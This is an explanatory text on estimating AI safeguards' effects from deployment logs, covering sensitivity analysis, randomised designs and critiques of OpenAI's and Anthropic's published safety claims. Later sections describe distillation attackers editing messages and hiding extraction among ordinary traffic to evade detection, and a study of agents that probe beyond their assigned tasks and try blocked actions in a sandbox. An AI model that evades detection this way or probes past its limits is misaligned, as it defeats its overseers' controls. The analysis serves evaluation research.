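E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

where R is the observed ratio, or one divided by it if it is below one. For the original log R is 2 and the E-value is 3.41. For the end of the interval nearest to no effect, a ratio of 0.59, it is 2.78. In the hidden-intent log, the apparent rise in high-risk harm has an E-value of only 2.23.

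*Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) quotes VanderWeele and Ding's guidance that a large E-value means considerable unmeasured confounding would be needed to explain the estimate away. Deciding what counts as large is harder, because the formula uses only the estimated ratio. It gives 3.41 for any halving of harm, however well the log records the reasons for exposure. The E-value can be judged against a cause that the log does record. In the original log, high risk was about 20 times as common among exposed conversations as unexposed ones, and it multiplied the rate of harm by 50. A hidden cause with ratios of 3.41 for both exposure and harm would be unremarkable by comparison. Studies of safeguards that react to danger therefore need larger E-values than studies of diet to be equally reassuring.

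*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) describes a medical analysis where a hidden factor that raised the likelihood of both treatment and outcome by 37% would have been enough to explain the result away. It also raises three objections to the method:

- E-values cannot handle complicated confounders with many dimensions.
- Some analyses assume that the two ratios are equal.
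- Some assume that every exposed person has the hidden cause.

The last two are partly misreadings. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) explains that the larger of the two ratios is smallest when they are equal. An E-value of 3.41 therefore means that at least one ratio must reach 3.41, whether or not they are equal. A prevalence of 100% among the exposed is the worst case in the derivation above, and a hidden cause of the same strength but lower prevalence would bias the estimate less. A low E-value is therefore weaker evidence against a result than it seems.

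The objection about many dimensions is stronger. The theorem covers several hidden causes together, but RR_UD then compares the most dangerous combination with the safest. Ten hidden features that each multiply harm by 1.5 have a joint ratio of about 58, so the limit still holds but rules out very little. Ding and VanderWeele also qualify their title. They need no assumptions to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the observed association, but concluding that no hidden cause is that strong requires an assumption.

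The G-value may be easier to use for an estimate in percentage points. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation*, it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the 95% interval, and it works with any estimator. In the original log it is 0.44 points. Hidden intent shifted the estimate by 0.675 points, so an equally strong cause that shifted it in the safeguard's favour could account for the full 0.44 points.

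### Letting the propensity scores be wrong

The marginal sensitivity model starts from the propensity score and assumes that the true odds of exposure, which account for the hidden cause, differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor Λ (lambda) in either direction. If Λ is 1, the hidden cause does not change the odds. In the hidden-intent log, the recorded odds for high-risk conversations are 4 to 1, but the true odds are 19 to 1 with malicious intent and 1.86 to 1 without it, so Λ must be at least 19/4, or 4.75.

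Each value of Λ gives a range for every weight. At Λ = 2, the weight of an exposed high-risk conversation could be anywhere from 1.125 to 1.5 instead of 1.25, and that of an unexposed one anywhere from 3 to 9 instead of 5. To find the lowest possible effect, the analyst gives harmful exposed conversations the smallest weight and harmless ones the largest, then does the reverse for unexposed conversations. Swapping the smallest and largest weights in both groups gives the highest possible effect. The results below are for high-risk conversations, where the true effect is −5 points.

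| Λ | Lowest possible effect (points) | Highest possible effect (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +1.75 | +1.75 |
| 1.2 | +0.1 | +3.1 |
| 2 | −6.7 | +6.2 |
| 4.75 | −28.3 | +10.9 |

A very slight hidden cause, with Λ a little above 1.2, is enough to remove the apparent rise. The range includes the true effect once Λ reaches about 1.8. At the correct value of 4.75, the range is too wide to be of much use, because the model limits only how much the hidden cause affects exposure and allows it to predict harm almost perfectly. The bounding factor uses the hidden cause's links to both exposure and harm.

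These ranges do not account for sampling error. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, use the bootstrap to include it. For a chosen Λ, the analyst finds the lowest and highest estimates in each bootstrap resample, then takes the 2.5th percentile of the lowest and the 97.5th percentile of the highest. In large samples, this interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time if Λ is large enough. The log does not determine Λ, so a developer should report the value at which the conclusion changes.

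### Negative controls

Sensitivity analysis assumes a hidden cause of a given size. A negative control checks for signs of one by applying the same analysis to something the safeguard cannot have affected. If the analysis finds an apparent effect there, that effect reflects confounding.

The natural negative control in a deployment log is the user's opening message, because it was written before the safeguard acted. Suppose a judge labels how openly malicious each opening message is, and flags 40% of those from malicious users and 2% of the others. Among high-risk conversations, it would then flag 24.6% of those exposed to the safeguard and 6.8% of those not exposed. The safeguard cannot have caused this 18-point gap, so the gap shows that the risk level in the log does not capture everything that affects exposure.

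An analyst can adjust for the judge's flag on the opening message, since it predates the safeguard. This lowers the estimated effect in high-risk conversations from +1.75 to +0.10 points. The adjustment removes only about a quarter of the bias, because most malicious users wrote opening messages that the judge did not flag.

A developer can also test a pseudo-treatment, since many classifiers run silently for a while before they start blocking. After adjusting for the recorded features, the developer should find no more harm in conversations that the silent classifier would have stopped than in the rest. Any remaining difference comes from confounding.

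Passing a negative-control test is weak evidence against confounding if the control shares few causes with the outcome. For example, a control based on opening messages would miss users who begin politely and make a dangerous request in their tenth message.

Proximal methods use such imperfect measurements to remove the bias. They need two kinds of proxy for the hidden cause, one related to the outcome and one to exposure, and each kind helps correct for the noise in the other. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, developed a version for extending randomised trials with outside records. For online services, they suggest earlier activity on unrelated features as the outcome-side proxy and technical factors such as network latency as the exposure-side proxy. The proxies must vary enough to track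 the hidden cause and must satisfy independence conditions that cannot be fully checked from the data. Malicious intent may leave too few traces in a log for these methods to work well.

### Job training and the search for a comparison group

Another way to judge log-based estimates is to compare them with experimental results where both exist. Economists have made this kind of comparison since LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986) replaced the control group in a randomised trial of job training with people from national surveys.

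The trial's participants had very poor job prospects, and many of the men had been addicted to drugs or had criminal records. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) gives the details. The male sample had 297 trainees and 425 controls, and training raised the trainees' 1978 earnings by about $886. The men in the two main survey groups had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trial's participants. LaLonde tried seven regression estimators and six comparison groups. Many of the estimates were large and negative, with modest standard errors, and tests of model fit did little to identify the good models.

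Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They used the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record and compared them only with survey members who had similar propensity scores. Their estimates came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for these men.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data and found that modern methods mostly agree with each other once the analyst compares only people whose recorded backgrounds overlap. Discarding 99% of a survey group to do this can raise the standard error by as little as about 30%. But they also ran a placebo test, in which they estimated the training's effect on earnings from before it began. The results generally did not support the assumption that the records of each man's background included every confounder, so the agreement with the trial may have been partly luck.

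The problem is still difficult for current software. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that Netflix uses for such analyses. The simple comparison gave a training effect of −$8,498 with one survey and −$15,205 with the other. The agent's median error was 19% of the true effect with the first survey and 52% with the second. Arguably the most useful result is that the agent's automated reviewer did not certify the second estimate in 19 of 20 runs, because overlap was so poor.

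### Two studies at Facebook

Job-training data differ greatly from software logs. Two studies at Facebook used data more like those logs, because an automated system decided who was exposed and the researchers had thousands of recorded features.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 randomised advertising experiments, with a median of about 7.3 million users each. Every experiment had a control group that never saw the ad. The researchers ignored that group and compared people who saw the ad with people who were eligible but did not see it, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They had more than 5,000 features per user and used deep learning for both the propensity and outcome models. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the ad increased an action among those who saw it.

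| Type of action | Experiment | Cross-fitted doubly robust estimator | Propensity-score strata |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjustment improved on the raw comparison in roughly four-fifths of cases, but the doubly robust estimates differed significantly from the experimental ones about three-quarters of the time.

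Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and the winner depends on the rival bids, remaining budgets and predictions at that moment. The company did not keep those details in a form researchers could use afterwards. The 5,000 features described the user but not the conditions at the moment the system made each decision.

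Eckles and Bakshy (2017) got much better results in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, which studied whether seeing a friend share a link makes someone share it too. Facebook had randomly hidden such posts for a small percentage of pairs of users and links. People shared 0.130% of the links they saw a friend share and 0.019% of those that Facebook hid from them, a ratio of 6.8. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which a user had not seen the link.

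| Features used for adjustment | Estimated ratio | Overestimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 195% |
| The above and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% |
| The above and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | under 10% |
| Experiment | 6.8 | |

One feature, a person's past sharing from the same website, accounted for most of the reduction in bias. People see links from a newspaper because their friends read it, and friends tend to have similar interests, so past sharing from that newspaper measures the interest that confounds the comparison. For websites that few people had shared before, there was almost no such history, and every adjusted estimate stayed badly biased.

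The outcome in this study was about as rare as harm in the constructed log's low-risk traffic, so a rare outcome does not by itself make an analysis fail. The advertising study shows that an analysis with many features can still fail. Both results support the earlier advice to record the information the safeguard used to make its decision, such as a router's exact score. The problem with the unpopular websites could also arise with new kinds of attack, because they have no history for an analyst to adjust for.

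### A small experiment and a replay

Jin and Syrgkanis show how to compare models validly when hidden traits of users affect both which model they choose and how they rate its output. They combine a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a replay that runs any model on stored contexts. They prove that the experiment and the replay are enough to identify the effect without the log, though the log can make the estimate more precise.

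Write x for the context, m for an output and a for a model. The experiment provides r(x, m), the average score that output m receives in context x when nobody chose the model. The replay provides the outputs that model a would give in that context. The value of the model there is the average score of those outputs:

value(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a produces for x

A model's overall value is its average value across contexts, and the effect of switching models is the difference between their overall values. The same calculation applies to a safeguard if one treats the system with the safeguard and the system without it as two models.

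For the hidden-intent log, a developer could take the opening messages of all 10,000 high-risk conversations, generate one reply to each with the safeguard on and one with it off, and have a judge label the 20,000 replies. If malicious users get more harmful answers because of how they word their requests, this would recover the true rates of 5% and 10%, since the model responds only to the wording. The experiment is less important here than in Jin and Syrgkanis's setting. They need it because a user's hidden tastes affect the ratings, whereas a judge who sees only the text does not know the user's intent. The experiment becomes important again if harm is defined by what the user later did with the answer.

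The theorem assumes a single exchange. The hidden trait must not affect the output once the stored context and the model are given, and Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge that this condition generally fails when people and models respond to each other over several turns. A malicious user who keeps pushing after a first refusal is one such case. The replayed outputs must also be of kinds that appeared in the experiment, and the experiment must cover the same population of contexts as the final estimate.

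They tested six estimators on summaries of news articles, measuring regret, the average score lost by picking the model an estimator recommends instead of the best one. With 2,000 logged outcomes and 20 randomised ones, regret was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that included the log. With 200 randomised outcomes, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. In a second test, on software fixes, which method did best depended on how much the score reflected whether the fix worked.

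These benchmarks used real outputs, but the researchers built the logs and experiments by resampling those outputs. In the summarisation test, the log alone worked almost as well as the log and experiment combined, so the simulated confounding was probably too mild to change the rankings much. The theorem is a stronger contribution than the results, which mainly suggest that a few hundred randomised outcomes can make a log of thousands nearly redundant.

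### Logging what the system could have done

Many AI systems are already partly random. A language model, for example, can give different replies to the same prompt. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* proposes using this randomness by also logging, for each interaction, an output that the system could have shown but did not, and how likely that output was relative to the one it showed. With this extra data, an analyst can estimate the effect of a feature of the output even if hidden causes affect both the user's preferences and the outputs the system could show.

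Suppose a model answers a certain distressed message with a crisis line 90% of the time and without one 10% of the time. Chance then decides which reply a particular user gets, regardless of that user's unrecorded state. The probabilities differ between messages, and weighting by the logged probabilities corrects for this, as it does with recorded propensities.

Collecting the data requires a second call to the model, which doubles the cost, but a developer can make these calls later, in batches, for a sample of conversations. If the provider does not reveal output probabilities, the developer can estimate how often the feature appears by sampling several more replies.

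The method measures the effect of a feature together with whatever else the system produces alongside it. Replies with a crisis line may also be longer and warmer, so the estimate includes the effect of those differences and does not isolate the crisis line. This still suits a developer who plans to make such replies more common. The method also requires the feature to vary randomly. If a classifier blocks everything above a fixed score, the outcome for those cases never varies, so there is no alternative to log.

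### The case for and against withholding a safeguard

In the hidden-intent example, the estimate from a million logged conversations had the wrong sign. A randomised test could detect the true effect of −5 points with far fewer. If a coin toss decided whether the safeguard was on in each of 1,000 high-risk conversations, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, which gives an 85% chance of a clear result.

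The experiment would cause 21 more harmful outputs on average, because about 400 of the 1,000 conversations would lose a safeguard they would otherwise have had and only about 100 would gain one. But a developer who trusted the log and switched the safeguard off would cause 469 more harmful outputs in every 100,000 conversations, so refusing to experiment could lead to more harm than experimenting.

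This arithmetic is persuasive only for moderate harms. The people harmed may be third parties who never used the system or agreed to a test, and no sample size justifies letting through instructions for a biological weapon. Medical ethics generally allows a trial to withhold a treatment only when experts are uncertain whether it is better than the alternative. Many safeguards meet that standard because they also refuse harmless requests and may push vulnerable people away. Where experts have no such uncertainty, the developer should look for a design that doesn't reduce anyone's protection.

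The cleanest such design generates the unprotected reply but never sends it. The user gets the protected reply, and a judge labels both. Like the replay, this live version cannot show how the user would have reacted to the unprotected reply. A developer can also compare two versions of a safeguard, so that everyone has one, or add the safeguard at random to conversations that would normally go without it.

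### Randomising at the margin

If a classifier blocks requests that score above 0.80, the developer presumably has no strong view about whether to block requests that score 0.79 or 0.81. The developer could toss a coin to decide whether to block each request that scores between 0.75 and 0.85, and keep the fixed rule for all other requests. Each request in that range then has a propensity score (its probability of being blocked) of one half, so hidden causes cannot bias the comparison. Unlike a comparison across a fixed threshold, this does not require harm to change smoothly with the score, but the result still applies only to requests that score near the threshold.

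The random assignment should stay the same when a user retries a request. Otherwise, a user whose request the safeguard blocks can resubmit it until it is assigned to run without the safeguard. Facebook's link experiment assigned each pair of user and link using a cryptographic hash, a function that always turns the same input into the same apparently random number. A developer could hash the account and the week, so that each account keeps the same assignment all week.

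If a developer already plans to release a safeguard in stages, it can randomise the order. Some accounts would have to wait anyway, so randomising changes only which ones. If a random half of accounts went first, and each half produced 50,000 conversations like those in the constructed log, the difference in harm would have a standard error of 0.059 points. With 20 conversations per user and the correlation assumed earlier, the standard error would be 0.083 points. Both are much smaller than an effect of 0.59 points. Because attackers can move between accounts, it is better to randomise whole organisations or regions where enough of them exist.

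When a detector decides when to use the safeguard, the rollout randomises only whether the safeguard is available, so estimating the effect of its use takes one more step. In the hidden-intent log, accounts without the safeguard would have harm in 1.18% of conversations and accounts with it in 0.71%. The whole difference of 0.47 points comes from the 17% of conversations in which the safeguard came on, so it reduced harm in those conversations by 0.47/0.17, or about 2.8 points. This estimate is free of hidden confounding, whereas adjusting the log for risk level would have given +0.8 points, an apparent increase in harm. Gordon and colleagues used the same division to find the effect of an ad on the people who saw it.

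## Judging published claims about safeguards

Companies rarely release the logs behind their claims, so readers usually can't redo the analysis. They can still check how far the published account answers seven questions:

1. What are the two conditions, which conversations do they cover, and what outcome does the number count?
2. Which conversations had the safeguard, and why those?
3. Who or what labelled the outputs, and did the same judge label both groups?
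4. Which confounders did the analyst adjust for, and did they all precede the safeguard?
5. Did each kind of conversation occur both with and without the safeguard?
6. How did the analyst calculate the interval, and which units did the calculation treat as independent?
7. How strong would a hidden cause have to be to explain the result?

The first three come first for a reason: an interval is only useful to someone who knows what quantity it surrounds.

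### OpenAI's 65–80% reduction

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT's responses in three kinds of sensitive conversation now fell short of the company's guidelines 65–80% less often. OpenAI offered evidence from real traffic, automated tests on fixed sets of hard conversations, and clinicians. The table shows the reduction in undesired responses for each type of evidence. The test figures are calculated from the published compliance rates, such as a rise from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania.

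| Kind of conversation | Share of messages | Real traffic, against GPT-5 of 15 August | Automated tests, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians' lower figures have a different baseline from the estimate based on real traffic, so they don't show that the estimate is too high. Both figures for psychosis and mania could be exactly right if GPT-4o, an older model, had given 43% fewer undesired responses than the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also rated responses to conversations chosen for their difficulty.

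Between August and October, OpenAI updated the model, expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the reduction for psychosis and mania to the model update, but the reduction for self-harm to the update and "additional safeguards" together. The combined effect of these changes is the right measure of whether ChatGPT became safer, but it is less useful to another developer deciding which changes to copy.

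A before-and-after comparison avoids the main problem in the constructed log, because the date, rather than a risk detector, decides which version a user gets. But no August conversation had the October version, so anything else that changed between the two months could also explain the difference. Students went back to school, and some users may have left because they disliked the new model. A calmer reply may also have ended conversations that would otherwise have included several further difficult messages, which changes the set of messages that OpenAI measures.

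A change in users is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because users would have had to change a lot in seven weeks. A 65% fall has an E-value of 5.2, which means that to explain all of it, some kind of conversation would have to be about five times as common among the relevant messages in August as in October, and about five times as likely as other conversations to get an undesired response.

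Changes in measurement are a more serious concern here, and the E-value does not account for them. Suppose a detector picks out 200 messages in August, of which 100 really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the model answers 30 of those badly. The measured rate is 15%. If a broader detector picks out 400 messages in October, including the same number of genuine ones, and the model still answers 30 badly, the measured rate is 7.5%. This is an apparent improvement of 50%, even though the model has not changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers for events this rare, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It does not say whether it used the same detector and guidelines for both months.

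The automated tests remove both problems because the two versions faced the same prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores of the 15 August and 3 October versions, as graded by language models. However, OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, which favours any new model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, and half of each model's failures are on prompts the other also fails. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 50%, although they are equally safe overall.

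The scores fit this pattern. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on the two tests OpenAI created for this launch, which cover mental health and emotional reliance, and by 47% and 44% on the two self-harm tests that already existed when the August version came out. The difference could also come from training, since OpenAI had previously done less work on mental health and emotional reliance. The update changed more than the model's handling of distress, since the October version also did better on several unrelated tests, including harassment and sexual exploitation, and slightly worse on factual accuracy.

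OpenAI gave no confidence interval for any of these figures. A random sample of a million messages would contain only about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania. If the model answered 40 of those badly in August and 14 of another 100 badly in October, the reduction would be 65%, with a confidence interval from about 40% to 80%. OpenAI presumably used a detector to find more of these messages, but a reader can't tell how many OpenAI labelled.

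OpenAI gave the sample sizes for the clinicians' ratings, so we can calculate a rough interval. The 39% reduction is based on 677 responses. If each model produced half of them and the clinicians objected to half of GPT-4o's, the interval runs from about 26% to 50%.

The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. If they judged independently and erred equally often in both directions, each was right about 85% of the time. Such errors make a reduction look smaller than it is. If the same is true of GPT-4o, a measured reduction of 39% would mean a true reduction of about 56%.

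The October version very likely handles these conversations better than the August one, since it did better in both real traffic and automated tests. The clinicians' ratings show only that it does better than GPT-4o. How much it improved for real users is much less certain. OpenAI could estimate this more precisely by running both versions on stored messages from both months and having one judge label all the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

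### Anthropic's claim about copied reasoning

In October 2026, Anthropic estimated that distillation attacks now harvest 90 to 99% less data, based on what it calls "early evidence". *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes a more specific version, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers.

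The two versions give the same range, since a tenfold fall is a 90% reduction and a hundredfold fall is a 99% reduction. The range is wide, because a tenfold fall leaves the attackers with ten times as much data as a hundredfold fall. Anthropic gave no confidence level for the range, so it isn't a confidence interval.

The number of tokens is also an imperfect measure of harm. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it, and they scored 80.4% and 71.8% respectively on a programming test, according to a Chinese news report on the announcement (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). A company that can get only the summaries can therefore still copy a great deal. *The Distillation Game* (2026) makes the same point about model outputs in general, which are useful for training even without the exact reasoning.

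As with OpenAI, the comparison is between two periods, and several measures began at different times. 许 reports that API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit Claude's earlier messages, a method attackers had used to extract its reasoning. Anthropic also introduced classifiers that block extraction attempts and banned tens of thousands of accounts. On 24 September, only 18 days before the announcement, it resumed charging for blocked requests.

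A fall could also happen without any safeguard, because a few organisations produce most of the known traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described three campaigns totalling more than 16 million exchanges, of which one company, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million. If a company with that share of the traffic finished collecting data for its next model, the total would fall by about 80%. The independent units are campaigns, not tokens or accounts, so an interval based on these three would be very wide.

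Attackers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. One network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed extraction with unrelated customer requests to avoid detection. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose it recognised 90 of every 100 units of extracted data before the new defences, and the recognised amount then fell a hundredfold.

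| | Recognised | Unrecognised | Total | True fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| After, if the unrecognised amount stays the same | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9-fold |
| After, if it triples | 0.9 | 30 | 30.9 | 3-fold |

The larger the measured fall in extraction, the more the true fall depends on how much extraction Anthropic missed. The measured fall could also be too small, because better classifiers may recognise extraction that went unnoticed before. Anthropic could estimate the share it misses by having a team run extraction campaigns without warning the people who look for them, then checking how much of that extraction those people found.

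The rule about new accounts allows a better test than a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic could compare extraction from accounts opened just before and just after 31 August over the same weeks, when the attackers' demand for data was the same. Attackers would probably move their work to the older accounts, which would make the rule look more effective than it was, so Anthropic would also need to check whether extraction from those accounts rose.

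Some attackers will move to other companies' models. According to 许, Anthropic has warned that this could undo one company's efforts. Anthropic's logs would then show a real fall in extraction from Claude, while total extraction across all companies' models stayed the same.

OpenAI has published attack success rates from an internal test. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This rate does not depend on how many attackers are active, but it covers only the attacks in the test. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that testing a defence without stating what the attacker can do may overestimate its effectiveness. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of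 succeeding at least once in about 350 attempts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats resistance to extraction and the detection of campaigns as separate measures of progress, which is sensible because neither can replace the other.

### A cohort of curious agents

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, answer more of the seven questions than either company does. They studied AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, the way epidemiologists follow smokers. The exposure was a behaviour of the agent, not a safeguard, but they use the result to suggest a safeguard.

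Researchers gave 200 agents, built on nine models, the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a simulated computer environment. It was clear which files each task required. Opening any other file in the task folder counted as curiosity, which occurred in 834 of the 3,600 tasks. Going beyond the assignment, for example by searching the system, opening something outside the folder or trying something the environment blocked, counted as probing, which occurred in 641. After adjustment for the model, the task and the number of commands so far, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high if the agent had already opened an unneeded file in that task as if it had never opened one (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). If the relationship is causal, preventing curiosity would prevent an estimated 25% of probing (5% to 38%).

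Much of this work is careful. Jiang and Colditz fixed the definitions and the analysis in a protocol at the start. They counted curiosity only if it came before the probing, which avoids immortal time bias. They scored the logs with fixed rules, and a separate language model's labels for probing matched the rules' labels in 98.4% of tasks. For the preventable share, they used a bootstrap that resampled whole agents. Only 72 agents ever probed, in nearly nine of their 18 tasks on average, so treating the tasks as independent would have made the intervals much too narrow.

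They also state that the causal reading requires adequate control of confounding, which cannot be confirmed from the data. One plausible hidden cause is being stuck, since an agent whose code keeps failing may look for help in the other files in its folder, then outside it. The number of commands captures this only partly, because a long task can also go smoothly. An agent's habits are another, because each agent kept a notebook between tasks and the analysis did not adjust for earlier probing. If the odds ratio is treated as a ratio of rates, its E-value is 3.3, but the E-value for the lower end of the interval is only 1.4, so a fairly weak hidden cause would be enough to make the result inconclusive.

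The trend over time does not rule out that curiosity causes probing. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed at 17–19%. If curiosity caused a quarter of all probing, this drop would have reduced probing by only about an eighth, too little for the study to distinguish from no change.

The small number of models also limits the conclusion. Resampling agents shows how much the estimate would vary with new agents built on the same nine models, but it leaves out differences between models. If the odds ratio typically ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 depending on the model, the interval for the average across models in general would run from about 0.99 to 3.9, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The interval for a single tenth model would also have to include the full spread between models, and would run from about 0.6 to 6.3.

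The biggest gap is that Jiang and Colditz estimate what would happen if agents were not curious, but the safeguard they suggest limits which files an agent can open. An agent that meets a locked file is still curious and may look for a way around the lock. Blocked attempts also count as probing. If agents still tried to open unneeded files in the same 834 tasks and the environment stopped them, the number of tasks scored as probing could rise from 641 to at least 834. Removing the extra files from the folder would avoid that problem, but agents might then start looking elsewhere sooner.

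Researchers could settle this with an experiment that removes the extra files for a random half of the agents. This would put no one at risk, since the agents work in a simulated environment. Because so few agents do all the probing, detecting a 25% reduction would take roughly 1,000 agents, or fewer if the researchers randomised within each model.
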